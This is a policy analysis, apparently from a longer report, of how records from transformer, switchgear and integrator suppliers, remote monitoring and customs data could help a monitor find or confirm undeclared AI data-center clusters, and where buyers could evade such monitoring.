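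Hanley Energy's work with ABB illustrates how information is divided between a component maker and an integrator, though it concerns low-voltage equipment. According to a promotional article by ABB, Hanley has 850 employees and builds switchgear around ABB's breakers for data centers in 34 markets. A major client asked for a full range of low-voltage switchgear, up to 5,000 amperes and certified to both IEC and UL standards, within 12 months. Hanley finished in 11 months and won a contract that guarantees its sales volumes for the next decade.

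ABB knows how many breakers Hanley buys and has some idea of future demand, because the two companies plan capacity years ahead. It probably also knows some of Hanley's clients, since Hanley includes them in meetings with ABB's engineers. But Hanley takes delivery of the breakers and decides which switchboard each one goes into. ABB claims that one in four data centers runs on its technology. Even if that is true, ABB may be able to identify far fewer of them from its sales records.

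Hanley's contract also shows how quickly an integrator can add a product. Hanley had to design the switchgear and get it certified under two sets of standards, but it could use another company's breakers and presumably their existing certificates. Low-voltage switchgear is easier to develop than medium-voltage switchgear, so 11 months may be optimistic for a medium-voltage module. An integrator that bought complete medium-voltage lineups and only mounted and connected them would avoid much of the extra development work.

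There is no official count of integrators, but at least eight substantial firms assemble power equipment for data centers: ABB, Eaton, Schneider, Siemens, Vertiv, Flex, Powell and Hanley. Many electrical contractors also build skids in their own workshops, and licensed panel builders can do the same. Several of the large integrators also make the main components, so a monitor would already want their records, but Hanley and the contractors would be new to its list.

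An operator can also do without an integrator by buying the equipment separately and paying contractors to install it on site. This takes more skilled labor at the site and usually more time, because workers can't assemble the electrical equipment in a factory while others put up the building. That may be a serious disadvantage for a commercial developer in a hurry. A government with its own engineers and construction companies could do the work internally, and then no outside firm would need the complete equipment list.

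Large operators sometimes buy the transformers and switchgear themselves, reserve production years ahead, and have the manufacturers ship everything to an integrator. Each manufacturer then knows who the operator is, and the integrator knows where the equipment will be installed. This arrangement is the most convenient for a monitor, because a manufacturer's records would lead to the integrator's, and vice versa.

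Companies that sell electricity on site can also stand between the manufacturer and the data center. ABB agreed to supply VoltaGrid with 35 more synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that help keep the voltage steady, along with eHouses, which are prefabricated buildings containing electrical equipment (ABB, 2026). VoltaGrid will use them to expand its power platform for data centers. As with LS Electric's sale to Bloom Energy, the manufacturer's order book shows a power company as the customer. VoltaGrid must know where each data center is and roughly how much power it uses, so its records would be useful. But an operator has such a supplier only if it decides not to rely on the grid and not to run the generators itself.

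Integrators are good sources of information about operators who have no reason to hide, but a buyer who wants to hide could choose an integrator that does not report, or do without one.

### Remote monitoring and warranty records

A manufacturer knows how much capacity it sold a customer, and can learn from connected equipment how much of it the customer uses. The large vendors all sell remote monitoring, including Schneider (EcoStruxure), ABB (ABB Ability) and Eaton (Brightlayer). Sensors measure temperatures, currents and breaker condition, and an on-site device sends the readings to the vendor's servers. The vendor's staff and software then check the readings for signs that equipment is about to fail.

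A customer's account in such a system typically lists the model and serial number of every connected device, often under a site name, with a history of alarms and readings. If the readings include current, a monitor could recognize the steady load of servers and see it grow as the owner installed more, which sales records would not show.

Power measurements are becoming more precise. Data-center operators wanted to bill tenants for the power they actually used, so Hanley asked ABB for better metering. ABB built sensors accurate to about 0.5% into its Emax 3 low-voltage breaker. Previously, a switchboard needed separate measuring transformers, and workers had to shut down the whole panel to replace one. The new breakers routinely collect accurate data on power use while the site runs, but the data goes only to the operator's own systems unless the operator agrees to share it.

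Customers can usually decline to share data from their equipment. Transformers and breakers need no outside data connection to work, and a relay opens a breaker using its own measurements. Remote monitoring is normally optional, and many vendors also sell software that runs entirely on the customer's own computers. Data-center operators often keep power equipment on a separate network for security, so the lack of a connection would not look suspicious. The owner of a secret site would lose little besides the vendor's help in predicting failures.

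Warranties add new information mainly when something breaks. If a site has 44 transformers with a two-year warranty, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the chance of at least one failure under warranty is 1 − 0.99⁸⁸, or about 59%. The 1% failure rate is illustrative, and an owner with spare transformers could replace a broken unit without making a claim.

Some warranties, particularly for complicated products such as a UPS, require the vendor to send its own technicians to the site to start up the equipment. A buyer can refuse, but it then gives up the warranty and has to pay for its own repairs.

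A government could close some of these gaps on its own territory, for example by requiring large users to register where they install major equipment. But the information would then come from the owners, and an owner prepared to break an AI agreement might also break the registration rule.

### Solid-state transformers and 800-volt distribution

New power designs could replace much of the equipment between the medium-voltage switchgear and the chips, along with some of its suppliers, mainly because AI racks use so much power. Many current racks distribute direct current internally at about 54 volts. A one-megawatt rack would need 18,500 amperes at this voltage, compared with 1,250 amperes at 800 volts. Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would support 800-volt direct current for racks planned for 2027.

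In a conventional data center, the UPS converts power to direct current and back, and power supplies in the racks then convert it to direct current again. With 800-volt distribution, the operator converts power to direct current once, before it reaches the racks, and connects batteries on the direct-current side. Each conversion wastes some energy, so having fewer of them saves electricity as well as equipment.

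An operator can produce 800-volt direct current with an ordinary distribution transformer followed by a rectifier, which turns alternating current into direct current. A solid-state transformer does both jobs. It converts medium-voltage alternating current to direct current, then uses semiconductor switches to turn that back into alternating current at thousands of cycles per second. This current passes through a small transformer, and a final rectifier converts it to direct current at 800 volts.

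The high frequency is what allows the transformer inside to be so small. For a sinusoidal voltage V, the core needs a cross-section of about

A = V / (4.44 × f × N × B)

where f is the frequency, N the number of turns in the winding and B the strongest magnetic field the core can carry. Raising the frequency from 60 to 10,000 cycles per second would reduce the area to 1/167 if nothing else changed. In practice the saving is smaller, because energy losses rise with frequency and designers have to use a weaker field. They also choose different core materials, such as ceramics called ferrites. A site that used only solid-state transformers at the distribution step would therefore need little grain-oriented steel there.

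At the end of 2026, solid-state transformers are still at an early stage. The U.S. Department of Energy has a program to fund prototypes and field demonstrations of new transformer types, including solid-state ones (Pereira, 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*). The industry hasn't settled on direct current either. Jerome McEvoy, Hanley's director for low-voltage switchgear, says the company can adapt quickly "once the industry makes decisions on technical direction."

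Investors are more confident. *Solid State Transformers Could Reshape AI Infrastructure* (Miller, 2026) reports that three startups raised a combined $280 million in a year. Their latest funding rounds in the table come from TechCrunch's *Why investors are going gaga over solid-state transformers*. The production plans come from Canary Media's coverage of Heron Power's funding and its earlier article, *A universal adapter for solar, batteries, EVs, and microgrids is here*.

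| Company | Latest funding | Production or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Heron Power | $140 million, February 2026 | Plans a US factory for 40 gigawatts a year, with full-scale production from the second half of 2027 |
| DG Matrix | $60 million, February 2026 | Planned to open a North Carolina factory in late 2025, for up to 1,000 units a year |
| Amperesand | $80 million, November 2025 | Has tested its transformers on Singapore's power grid |

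Established companies are interested too. Eaton agreed to buy a fourth startup, Resilient Power, in 2025, and Siemens is working on a similar product. MarketsandMarkets' *US Data Center TAM Assessment* lists Eaton, Hitachi Energy and the other three startups as leading vendors for American data centers.

Heron has the largest ambitions. Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive, founded the company in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Heron Power raises $140M to build 40GW US solid-state transformer manufacturing facility* (2026). It has lined up 50 gigawatts of orders, more than its planned factory would make in a year. But Canary Media describes the customers as prospective, so some of these orders may never become firm. Heron expects to have made only hundreds of megawatts of equipment by the end of 2027, enough for a few sites of 100 MW each.

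If Heron succeeds, a monitor could see a large part of American data-center construction in the company's order book. Data centers are about a third of its business, Baglino says in *Heron Power raises $140M to ramp production of grid-altering tech*. A third of 40 gigawatts is about 13 gigawatts, slightly more than all the data-center capacity that Tom's Hardware expected the United States to add in 2026. A medium-voltage unit with an 800-volt output would also be easier to recognize than a 480-volt transformer, because far fewer kinds of customer would want one. Charging stations for electric trucks might use something similar, but a hospital would not.

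For now, though, no buyer has to use a solid-state transformer. An owner who wanted 800 volts could buy ordinary transformers and rectifiers, and one who wanted a proven design could keep alternating current up to the racks. Either owner could buy from any maker of distribution transformers. So even if very few companies supplied solid-state transformers for several years, a selective buyer would have no difficulty.

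In the longer term, the change will probably bring in more manufacturers. A solid-state transformer is mostly power electronics, so companies that make solar inverters and fast car chargers already have many of the necessary skills. China has many such companies. Newcomers will have to prove that their products can survive lightning surges and short circuits at medium voltage, where ordinary electronics companies have little experience. Some startups will fail, and others may be acquired by larger companies, as Resilient Power was. The number of makers could easily rise and then fall before the market settles.

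The semiconductors in these transformers could become a new shared component. They are often silicon carbide switches, which can handle higher voltages and switch faster than ordinary silicon ones. Infineon, a German chipmaker, supplies them to DG Matrix, according to TechInsights' *Infineon and DGX Matrix collaborate to advance power infrastructure for datacenters* (2026). A monitor would have the same problem with these chips as with core steel, because carmakers and solar companies also buy silicon carbide, and Infineon's customer is DG Matrix rather than the data center.

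Operators will still need medium-voltage switchgear, but they will need different breakers on the 800-volt direct-current side. Direct current never falls to zero by itself, so a breaker has to force it to zero, which some designs do with semiconductors. The need for different breakers could open part of the low-voltage market to new companies as well.

A simpler power chain would also mean fewer purchases for a monitor to see. Baglino claims that Heron's product can remove 70% of the equipment. If this reduced ten independent orders to three, then at 35% coverage the chance of seeing at least one would fall from 99% to 73%. The monitor might find fewer sites but have less doubt about them, because each remaining order would be larger and easier to recognize.

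## Whether suppliers can reveal clusters at the grid connection

New power electronics may replace much of the equipment inside a data center, but a site that takes power from the transmission grid still needs a few large transformers to step the voltage down. The makers of these transformers can reveal large clusters only if buyers have no adequate alternative to the makers that report (premise 3) and every cluster of concern buys a main transformer (premise 4).

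### How many firms make main power transformers

The number of companies that make large power transformers depends on how "large" is defined. The US Department of Energy and GAO, the US government's audit office, set the threshold at 100 MVA. The US International Trade Commission's *Large Power Transformers from South Korea* (2024), a review of import duties, covers liquid-filled transformers with a top rating of 60 MVA or more. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a draft report from a council of executives that advises the US president, instead includes all transformers above 34.5 kV.

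Data centers buy transformers on both sides of these limits. The two 100 MVA units at the Pittsburg site just meet the Energy Department's limit. The three 60 MVA units in the earlier 100 MW example count as large under the Trade Commission's and NIAC's definitions but not the Energy Department's, and the 40 MVA units in Schneider's reference design count as large only under NIAC's.

Ten American producers answered the Trade Commission's questionnaire, and together they accounted for the vast majority of US production of transformers of 60 MVA and up in 2023. Participants in the review include Delta Star, Hitachi Energy, Prolec GE, Pennsylvania Transformer Technology and the American subsidiary of Hyosung, a South Korean group. Four producers in South Korea and 12 importers also answered.

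The supposedly narrow market for large power transformers has many makers. By a rough comparison, it is about as concentrated as the United States market for liquid-filled distribution transformers, where seven firms supply over 80% of units sold. In 2010, six American plants met about 15% of the country's demand for units of 60 MVA and up, according to *Large Power Transformers*, an engineering course from FDA, Inc. American production has probably become less concentrated since then, though mergers have offset some of the change. SPX Transformer Solutions, one of four makers in the United States Domestic Transformer Manufacturers Coalition (2021), is now part of Prolec GE.

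Many other makers are in Europe and Asia. They include TBEA, XD Group and Baoding Tianwei in China, BHEL and CG Power in India, and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. Several dozen firms worldwide can probably make a 60 MVA transformer. Fewer can make units well above 100 MVA, and even fewer can make the 300 MVA units that might suit a gigawatt site.

More suppliers make transformers below 60 MVA, because wind farms and small substations use them too. A data center's designer can to some extent choose which size class to buy. To carry its 105 MVA load with one transformer out of service, a 100 MW site needs either three transformers of at least 52.5 MVA or four of at least 35 MVA, so it could use four of Schneider's 40 MVA units.

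### Why more firms don't make them

Production is hard to automate because each unit is custom-designed. Workers wind paper-insulated copper mostly by hand into coils that can be taller than a person, and a mistake may not show up until the final test. NIAC reports that American factories struggle to attract and keep workers, partly because the training is demanding and some plants are in rural areas with few people to hire.

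The final test of a transmission-voltage transformer needs a special hall. To imitate lightning, engineers typically apply a surge of 750 to 900 kV to a 230 kV winding, compared with 150 or 200 kV for a 34.5 kV winding. A maker of medium-voltage switchgear can test one sample and then sell copies, but every transformer at transmission voltages has to pass the surge test, so a factory with one hall can ship only as many units as it can test there.

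Only a few firms make tap changers, which adjust a transformer's output voltage by changing the number of winding turns in use. The output voltage is the input voltage multiplied by N₂/N₁, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of turns in the input and output windings. If the grid voltage falls by 5%, using 5% fewer input turns restores the output. An on-load tap changer does this without interrupting the current. It touches the next contact before leaving the old one, and resistors limit the current that briefly circulates between the two. It may have to switch hundreds of thousands of times in its life.

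Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen, in Germany, is the best-known maker of tap changers. Hitachi Energy also makes them, and Huaming, in Shanghai, is the main Chinese supplier. Their records would be more useful to a monitor than a steel mill's. A three-phase transformer usually needs one tap changer, which has to match its voltage and current, and the maker may later send technicians to the site to inspect it. Reinhausen's order book could therefore help a monitor check the reports of many transformer factories at once. But Chinese factories can buy from Huaming, and an owner who can tolerate some variation in voltage can use a simpler switch that workers set with the power off.

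### Full order books

Waiting times are better evidence for premise 3 than the number of makers. NIAC cites Wood Mackenzie figures showing that the average wait for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to around 120 weeks in 2024, with a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. One American factory quoted five years. POWER reports that in the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Demand for substation transformers had more than doubled since 2019, and the average price of a power transformer had risen by 77%.

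The shortage seems to have continued into 2026. In March, Edmonds (2026) wrote in *I help manage one of the world's most constrained supply chains* that waits were still getting longer. He gives no figures, and because he manages transformer supply for Hitachi Energy in North America, he has an interest in persuading customers to order early.

If every factory has sold its output for the next two years, a buyer who wants to avoid the makers that report can get little from those that do not. But these averages describe ordinary customers. The broker Patrick Tarver says he can deliver substation transformers of every voltage class in 12 to 14 months. A government could also tell a state-owned maker to put the government's project first.

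Waits may get shorter as new capacity opens. Besides its new plant in Virginia, Hitachi Energy is spending CA$270 million to nearly triple its output of large transformers at a factory in Quebec. Virginia Transformer expects to raise output at its plant in Georgia by 70%, and HD Hyundai Electric is expanding in Alabama.

Some of NIAC's proposals for easing the shortage would also weaken premise 3. The council wants utilities and manufacturers to agree on standard designs, which would make large transformers easier to resell or stock. It also proposes a "virtual reserve" of transformers, with the US government as buyer of last resort, though an American monitor could at least track that reserve.

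### Three transformers from one factory

Even a severe shortage may leave enough supply for one site, because a 100 MW site needs only three main transformers.

Suppose 1,000 transformers of 60 MVA or more reach a market each year, and a new buyer could get a tenth of what the non-reporting makers produce. If reporting makers have a share c of the market, the buyer could get 100 × (1 − c) units from the others. That is fewer than three only if c exceeds 97%. A gigawatt site could use 19 units of 60 MVA, including one spare, and the buyer would get fewer than 19 only if c exceeds 81%. The table compares these thresholds with those for distribution transformers, and adds a case where the shortage leaves only one main transformer in fifty available.

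| Equipment | Share of non-reporting output the buyer can get | Coverage needed, 100 MW | Coverage needed, 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution transformers | one in ten | 96% | 56% |
| Main transformers | one in ten | 97% | 81% |
| Main transformers | one in fifty | 85% | 5% |

The figure of 1,000 units is only illustrative, but the comparison shows that if both kinds of transformer are equally available, a monitor needs higher coverage to catch a buyer through main transformers at the grid connection than through distribution transformers. The grid connection is the better place to look only while main transformers are much scarcer. Even then, a buyer willing to pay more could take three other customers' places in the queue, and those customers would probably see it as an ordinary delay, since delays are common in this market.

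A government can get close to this coverage on its own territory. The U.S. International Trade Commission received answers from producers and importers covering the vast majority of American production, virtually all imports from South Korea and a large majority of other imports. Its review also includes data on bids, which a monitor could use to see enquiries as well as orders. The commission removes companies' confidential data from the public version. So American and South Korean makers already give a government commercially sensitive information about these transformers, although the Korean makers had a strong reason to cooperate because the import duties on their products were under review.

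"The vast majority" might still not be enough. If it means 95%, the missing 5% would be 50 transformers a year in the example above, and the buyer could get five of them. A reporting law would have to cover the smallest producers and importers too.

International monitoring is much harder. A Chinese buyer could order all three transformers from TBEA, and the order would not appear in reports from American, European and South Korean makers, even if every one of them reported completely. Premise 3 would then hold only if makers in the monitored state reported honestly. An agreement might require this, but a monitor would need a way to check the reports, such as inspecting the factories. Inspecting a few dozen factories that make large transformers is at least more realistic than inspecting every maker of distribution transformers, since China and India have many small manufacturers.

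### How much power a site can take at medium voltage

Premise 4 fails for any cluster that can run on a medium-voltage connection. The local utility decides at what voltage to serve a customer, usually based on the customer's load and which lines run nearby. There is therefore no universal limit on the load a utility will serve at medium voltage, but the capacity of a circuit gives a rough one.

Many medium-voltage circuits in North America use switches and connectors rated at 600 amperes. The three-phase formula gives the maximum power each circuit can carry. The table converts this power into a number of chips at 1.31 kW per chip. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a site with 100,000 H100 chips needs a power system designed for about 131 MW, including cooling in hot weather and a 5% margin.

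| Supply voltage | Capacity at 600 amperes | Load at a power factor of 0.95 | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.47 kV | 13.0 MVA | 12.3 MW | 9,400 |
| 24.9 kV | 25.9 MVA | 24.6 MW | 18,800 |
| 34.5 kV | 35.9 MVA | 34.1 MW | 26,000 |

Utilities rarely let one customer fill a circuit, because they want spare capacity to carry a neighboring circuit's load if that circuit fails. The practical limit per circuit is therefore probably nearer 10 MW at the lowest of these voltages and 20 to 30 MW at 34.5 kV. A customer can also take several circuits. Siemens' 136 MW design for AI systems, which connects at 34.5 kV, would need at least four. For loads this large, a utility would often prefer to connect the customer at high voltage, or might build a substation next to the site.

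A medium-voltage customer's power still passes through a main transformer, but the utility owns it. If the nearest substation has spare capacity, the utility doesn't need to order a new transformer. If the substation is full, the utility orders one much like it would buy for a growing suburb, and the manufacturer may never learn that a data center prompted the order.

With newer chips, the same grid connection can support more computing. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same performance. Its *CoreWeave Chester VA* estimates that 82 MW of server power at a Virginia site runs the equivalent of 88,000 H100s, which is close to Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio. At a second site, described in Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*, 16 MW of server power runs the equivalent of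 20,000 H100s, or about 12,500 per 10 MW. A limit stated in megawatts therefore allows more computing each year.

### What satellites can find at the same size

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for satellite detection at about 10 MW, close to the size at which a site on the lowest-voltage circuits would start to need its own main transformer. Transformer records would therefore probably reveal few sites that satellites miss. If satellites only worked well above 100 MW, the records would be valuable even with all these gaps.

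The limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program missed four sites, all below 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained or how many ordinary buildings the program mistook for data centers.

Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could recognize half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might work well at 5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the sample provides little evidence about sites whose owners are trying to hide them.

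Cooling gives a physical reason to expect a limit in this range. Large cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A 10 MW AI site fits in about 2,000 square meters, so a row of towers beside it looks unusual for a building that size. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

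Main-transformer records would therefore do little to find sites too small for satellites. Where the utility offers 34.5 kV, the records could even miss a site that is visible from space, since a 25 MW site might never need its own main transformer. The substation of a larger site is often visible too. Scher and Thiergart expect satellite images to show new power infrastructure, though they warn that data centers may be difficult to tell from other industrial buildings. They also suggest using geophysical sensors to look for underground construction. Transformer records could help find an underground site, because burying the servers does not reduce the power they need.

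### Sites that generate their own power

An owner can avoid the grid connection by generating power on site. Newkirk and colleagues model a site powered by a gas plant, where nothing operates above medium voltage. The generators produce power at 13 to 19 kV, transformers raise it to 34.5 kV to carry it around the campus, and other transformers lower it to 480 volts in the data halls.

Some of the step-up transformers could still be large. A 60 MW generator needs a transformer of slightly more than 60 MVA, which falls in the Trade Commission's class even if neither side is at high voltage. A monitor would see the order if it defined its class by capacity, but not if it used NIAC's voltage limit.

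Fuel cells can also remove the need for these transformers. They turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without a turbine. Bloom Energy's units each deliver a few hundred kilowatts at low voltage, so ordinary distribution transformers are big enough to connect them to the rest of the site. LS Electric's order for Bloom's project in Pennsylvania is consistent with this, since the order consists of 38 kV switchgear and distribution transformers.

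Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure switched from turbines to fuel cells for a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe an original plan with two separate gas-powered grids, East and West, with 34 turbines in the West grid alone. Under each application, emissions would stay just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. In December 2025, the state's environment department found that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388. Oracle withdrew both turbine applications on April 27, 2026, and applied to use Bloom's fuel cells, with a target of about 37 tons.

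The change may have removed dozens of step-up transformers from the project. But Knuhtsen and colleagues do not give the site's voltages, and a campus this large might use high voltage internally. The planned pipeline could deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, or about 4.9 gigawatts of heat, which is enough for 2.4 gigawatts of electricity if the fuel cells are 50% efficient. Carrying all of that electricity at 34.5 kV would take about 70 circuits of 600 amperes. That is feasible if each group of fuel cells supplies the building next to it, but the owner might prefer a high-voltage line if the buildings have to share power.

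The project is public knowledge. The state received about 7,155 comments on the turbine applications, and anyone who reads the pipeline filings can estimate the size of the site, as above. The pipeline has become the main obstacle. In March 2026, New Mexico refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review in May. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029, while Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. A government could keep the paperwork for such a project secret but would have more trouble hiding the construction of a long pipeline.

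Solar power would be even harder to hide, though it could eliminate more transformers. In one design that Newkirk and colleagues model, direct current from the panels crosses the campus at ±10 kV, and power electronics lower the voltage at the data halls. This design has the lowest cost in 85% of the US locations they studied when they include the value of starting earlier. But if solar panels produce 18% of their maximum output on average, as NIAC assumes, supplying 100 MW around the clock takes at least 556 MW of panels, which would cover roughly ten square kilometers.

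It is unclear how many sites will generate all their own power. Developers have a strong incentive to do so, since a new grid connection can take more than five years in some regions. But gas turbines also have waiting lists of four to seven years, according to Newkirk and colleagues, and many of the announced projects may never open. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes Project Matador, which its developer, Fermi America, lists as under construction, although satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months because the company had not signed a tenant.

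### Which sites need a new main transformer

The table combines the limits for grid circuits with the on-site designs. The boundaries are approximate and would shift with the local utility's rules.

| Site | Likely connection | New main transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, up to about 10 MW | One medium-voltage circuit | Usually none |
| Grid, about 10 to 35 MW | One 34.5 kV circuit, or several at lower voltages | Only if the utility's substation is full; the utility buys it |
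| Grid, about 35 to 100 MW | Several 34.5 kV circuits, or high voltage | Usually; the owner or the utility buys it |
| Grid, above about 100 MW | High voltage, or a dedicated utility substation | Almost always; the owner or the utility buys it |
| On-site generation, any size | Medium voltage, perhaps with high voltage on the largest campuses | Possibly none, though large turbines need large step-up transformers |

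Premise 4 is therefore reasonable for grid-connected sites above about 100 MW, enough power for roughly 76,000 H100s. The main exception is a site that reuses an existing substation, such as one from a closed factory. Between 35 and 100 MW, the premise is usually true, but the utility may buy the transformer, in which case a monitor would need both the manufacturer's and the utility's records to link it to a data center.

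## What incomplete supplier records can still show

Supplier records would have gaps at both voltages. A buyer of medium-voltage equipment can usually find a maker that does not report, and one such maker could supply all the main transformers for a 100 MW site. The monitor may still learn something from these records, depending on what it wants to know.

### Proof, leads and confirmation

Proof means ruling out any hidden cluster above a certain size. A lead is a reason to look at a buyer or site that the monitor was not already investigating. Confirmation is evidence for or against an existing suspicion, for example that a known site is larger than its owner has declared.

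Medium-voltage records could rule out a hidden 100 MW site only if the monitor traced almost every transformer. By the earlier estimate, about 10,000 units of a suitable size reach American buyers each year, and 44 are enough to build such a site. The monitor could therefore leave at most 43 untraced, which means following 99.6% of a year's supply to known addresses. Even then, a patient buyer could collect enough units over several years. Koopmanschap and Barten do this kind of accounting for AI chips and still expect that roughly a million cannot be traced to an owner. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. At 1.31 kW per chip, such a cluster would need about 1.3 gigawatts, so even the chip records rule out very little.

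Finding nothing is also weak evidence that there is no hidden cluster. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has one, and its records cover 35% of bulk orders. If it searches the records and finds no sign of a cluster, the probability falls to (0.1 × 0.65) ÷ (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9), or 6.7%. If the state would have bought only from makers that do not report, the search would have found nothing whether or not a cluster existed, and the probability stays at 10%.

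Supplier records can more realistically provide leads on new sites, because the largest operators reserve transformers and switchgear well before the walls go up, as Knuhtsen and colleagues note. A satellite image taken at that stage would show an empty field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that commercial images work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding data centers from scratch. Koopmanschap and Barten seem more optimistic and recommend satellites as a first filter above 10 MW. But recognizing a data center in an image of the right building is much easier than searching a whole country, and a monitor with a delivery address would know where to look.

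Medium-voltage records are most useful for checking a site the monitor already knows about. With an address, the monitor only has to ask makers what they delivered there, rather than recognize a cluster among thousands of ordinary orders. If the owner declared 100 MW and the records list 88 transformers of 3 MVA, the site could be 100 MW with every path duplicated or 200 MW with shared spares. An inspector could tell which by looking at how the transformers are connected. A count well above 88 would be hard to explain at a 100 MW site.

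A low count is less informative, because the owner may have bought the rest from makers that do not report. The records can therefore show that a site is larger than declared but cannot show that it isn't. They could still help with design checks, which Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear inspections. Inspectors visit a site during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms, and they could compare a delivery list with the owner's drawings.

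Baker and colleagues also count suppliers' employees among the people who might report a violation. Even if a company refuses to share its records, somebody who worked on the order could still come forward with a lead.

### How much a commercial tracker can find

SemiAnalysis already tracks data-center suppliers for profit. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work there, say the company's model covers more than 550 equipment suppliers in 75 subcategories, "mapped to over 6,000 facilities globally", and estimates how much each major supplier depends on each project. They do not define "facilities", which could mean data centers, suppliers' factories or both.

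In addition to supplier data, SemiAnalysis uses software to search thousands of local government and utility websites for filings, which it compares with satellite images. It also orders new images of particular sites on particular days, visits some sites, and asks regulators for documents that exist only on paper.

All of this comes from a vendor's description of its own product. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the model is not public, so outsiders can't check its accuracy. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention several delays that they predicted correctly, but a company that sells forecasts has little reason to report its wrong predictions.

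One of their examples illustrates confirmation. In September 2025, an executive on the New Jersey project mentioned earlier claimed that a 50 MW building was about to be finished. A satellite image from December 15 showed that workers still had not installed all the chillers for its second half. The image corrected the claim, but the project was already public.

Projects are hard to count even when companies announce them in press releases. Sightline Climate, another research firm, estimated that about 5 gigawatts of the American capacity due in 2026 was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that two large operators were building more than that for themselves. Either Sightline missed most of the construction or SemiAnalysis's count is badly off.

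A concealed cluster would be harder still, because SemiAnalysis compares its supplier data with public permits, investor presentations and local news coverage, all of which the owner would try to avoid. Some suppliers are hard to identify even at well-known sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe American companies that broker equipment for Chinese makers, and customers who don't want to admit buying it. xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the most closely watched data centers in the world, yet even these specialists write only that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "likely" uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese maker Sieyuan.

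### The transformers at Colossus

By then, journalists had found import records for some of xAI's Chinese transformers. Oligarch Watch posted the original report, *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, on November 25, 2025. It used bills of lading, which list the goods a carrier has accepted and who will receive them. Datamyne, a trade-data company, compiles them from US customs data.

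Oligarch Watch found at least eight shipments from China since October 2024. They contained 2,218 metric tons of three-phase transformers filled with mineral oil, in 1,069 packages. Some were rated between 650 and 10,000 kVA, a range that includes data center distribution transformers, and others were rated above 10,000 kVA.

The weight gives a rough idea of the site's size. If a 3 MVA liquid-filled transformer weighs about 8 tonnes, 2,218 tonnes is equivalent to 277 of them, enough for about 630 MW. The true figure must be lower because some of the weight was in larger units, which serve the same load at an earlier step. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the local utility planned to supply the site with 300 MW. The import records are consistent with that figure but are not enough to derive it. The number of packages is even less useful because they average only 2.1 tonnes,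 so many probably held radiators and other parts the maker packed separately.

The records listed the importer as CTC Property LLC, an affiliate that manages the data center, so a search for "xAI" would have missed the shipments. Oligarch Watch knew the site, the company and presumably the affiliate before it looked. The records therefore served as confirmation rather than a lead, adding the origin and approximate quantity of equipment at a site that was already well known.

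The Chinese shipping records did not cover all of xAI's transformers either. xAI had publicized a purchase from Hyosung HICO, a South Korean-owned company that builds some of its components in the United States. A monitor with only the Chinese records would have undercounted the site's transformers.

The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* added that the transformers came through Shanghai. xAI's entire reply, printed in the article, was "Legacy Media Lies," and it did not specify what was false. The Daily Beast credited Oligarch Watch with the discovery and cited the same customs data, so the two articles amount to one source. Any error in the affiliate's records would probably appear in both.

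### What customs codes reveal

Customs authorities classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of codes whose first six digits mean the same thing in every participating country. The two classes in the Colossus records match two of its codes.

| Code | Equipment |
|---|---|
| 8504.22 | Liquid-filled transformers above 650 kVA and up to 10,000 kVA |
| 8504.23 | Liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kVA |
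| 8504.34 | Dry-type transformers above 500 kVA |
| 8535.21 | Automatic circuit breakers above 1 kV and below 72.5 kV |
| 8537.20 | Assembled switchboards and panels above 1 kV |

Customs code 8504.22 covers both the 3 MVA transformers that data centers buy and units for supermarkets, car plants, solar farms and small substations. Countries can add digits to subdivide the code, but only by technical features such as capacity, so the extra digits would not separate a data center's 3 MVA transformer from a factory's.

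Governments publish totals for each code by month and country of origin. These totals could reveal a surge like the one in American imports from China, but not who caused it. A single site would not produce a visible surge, because the 44 units needed for 100 MW would be about half a percent of the more than 8,000 "high-power" transformers that China sent to the United States in ten months. The test for import surges that Wasil and colleagues propose might still work in a small country that normally imports few transformers.

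Bills of lading are more useful because they name the buyer, but the published American ones cover only goods that arrive by sea. Mexico is a major supplier and sends many of its transformers by truck. Importers can also ask US customs to keep their names out of the published records, though the agency would still have the names. A government monitor would therefore see more than Oligarch Watch could.

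Domestic purchases never appear in customs data. A transformer shipped from a factory in Missouri to a data center in Texas crosses no border, and neither does one that a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese data center. Customs records are therefore least useful in countries with large domestic transformer industries.

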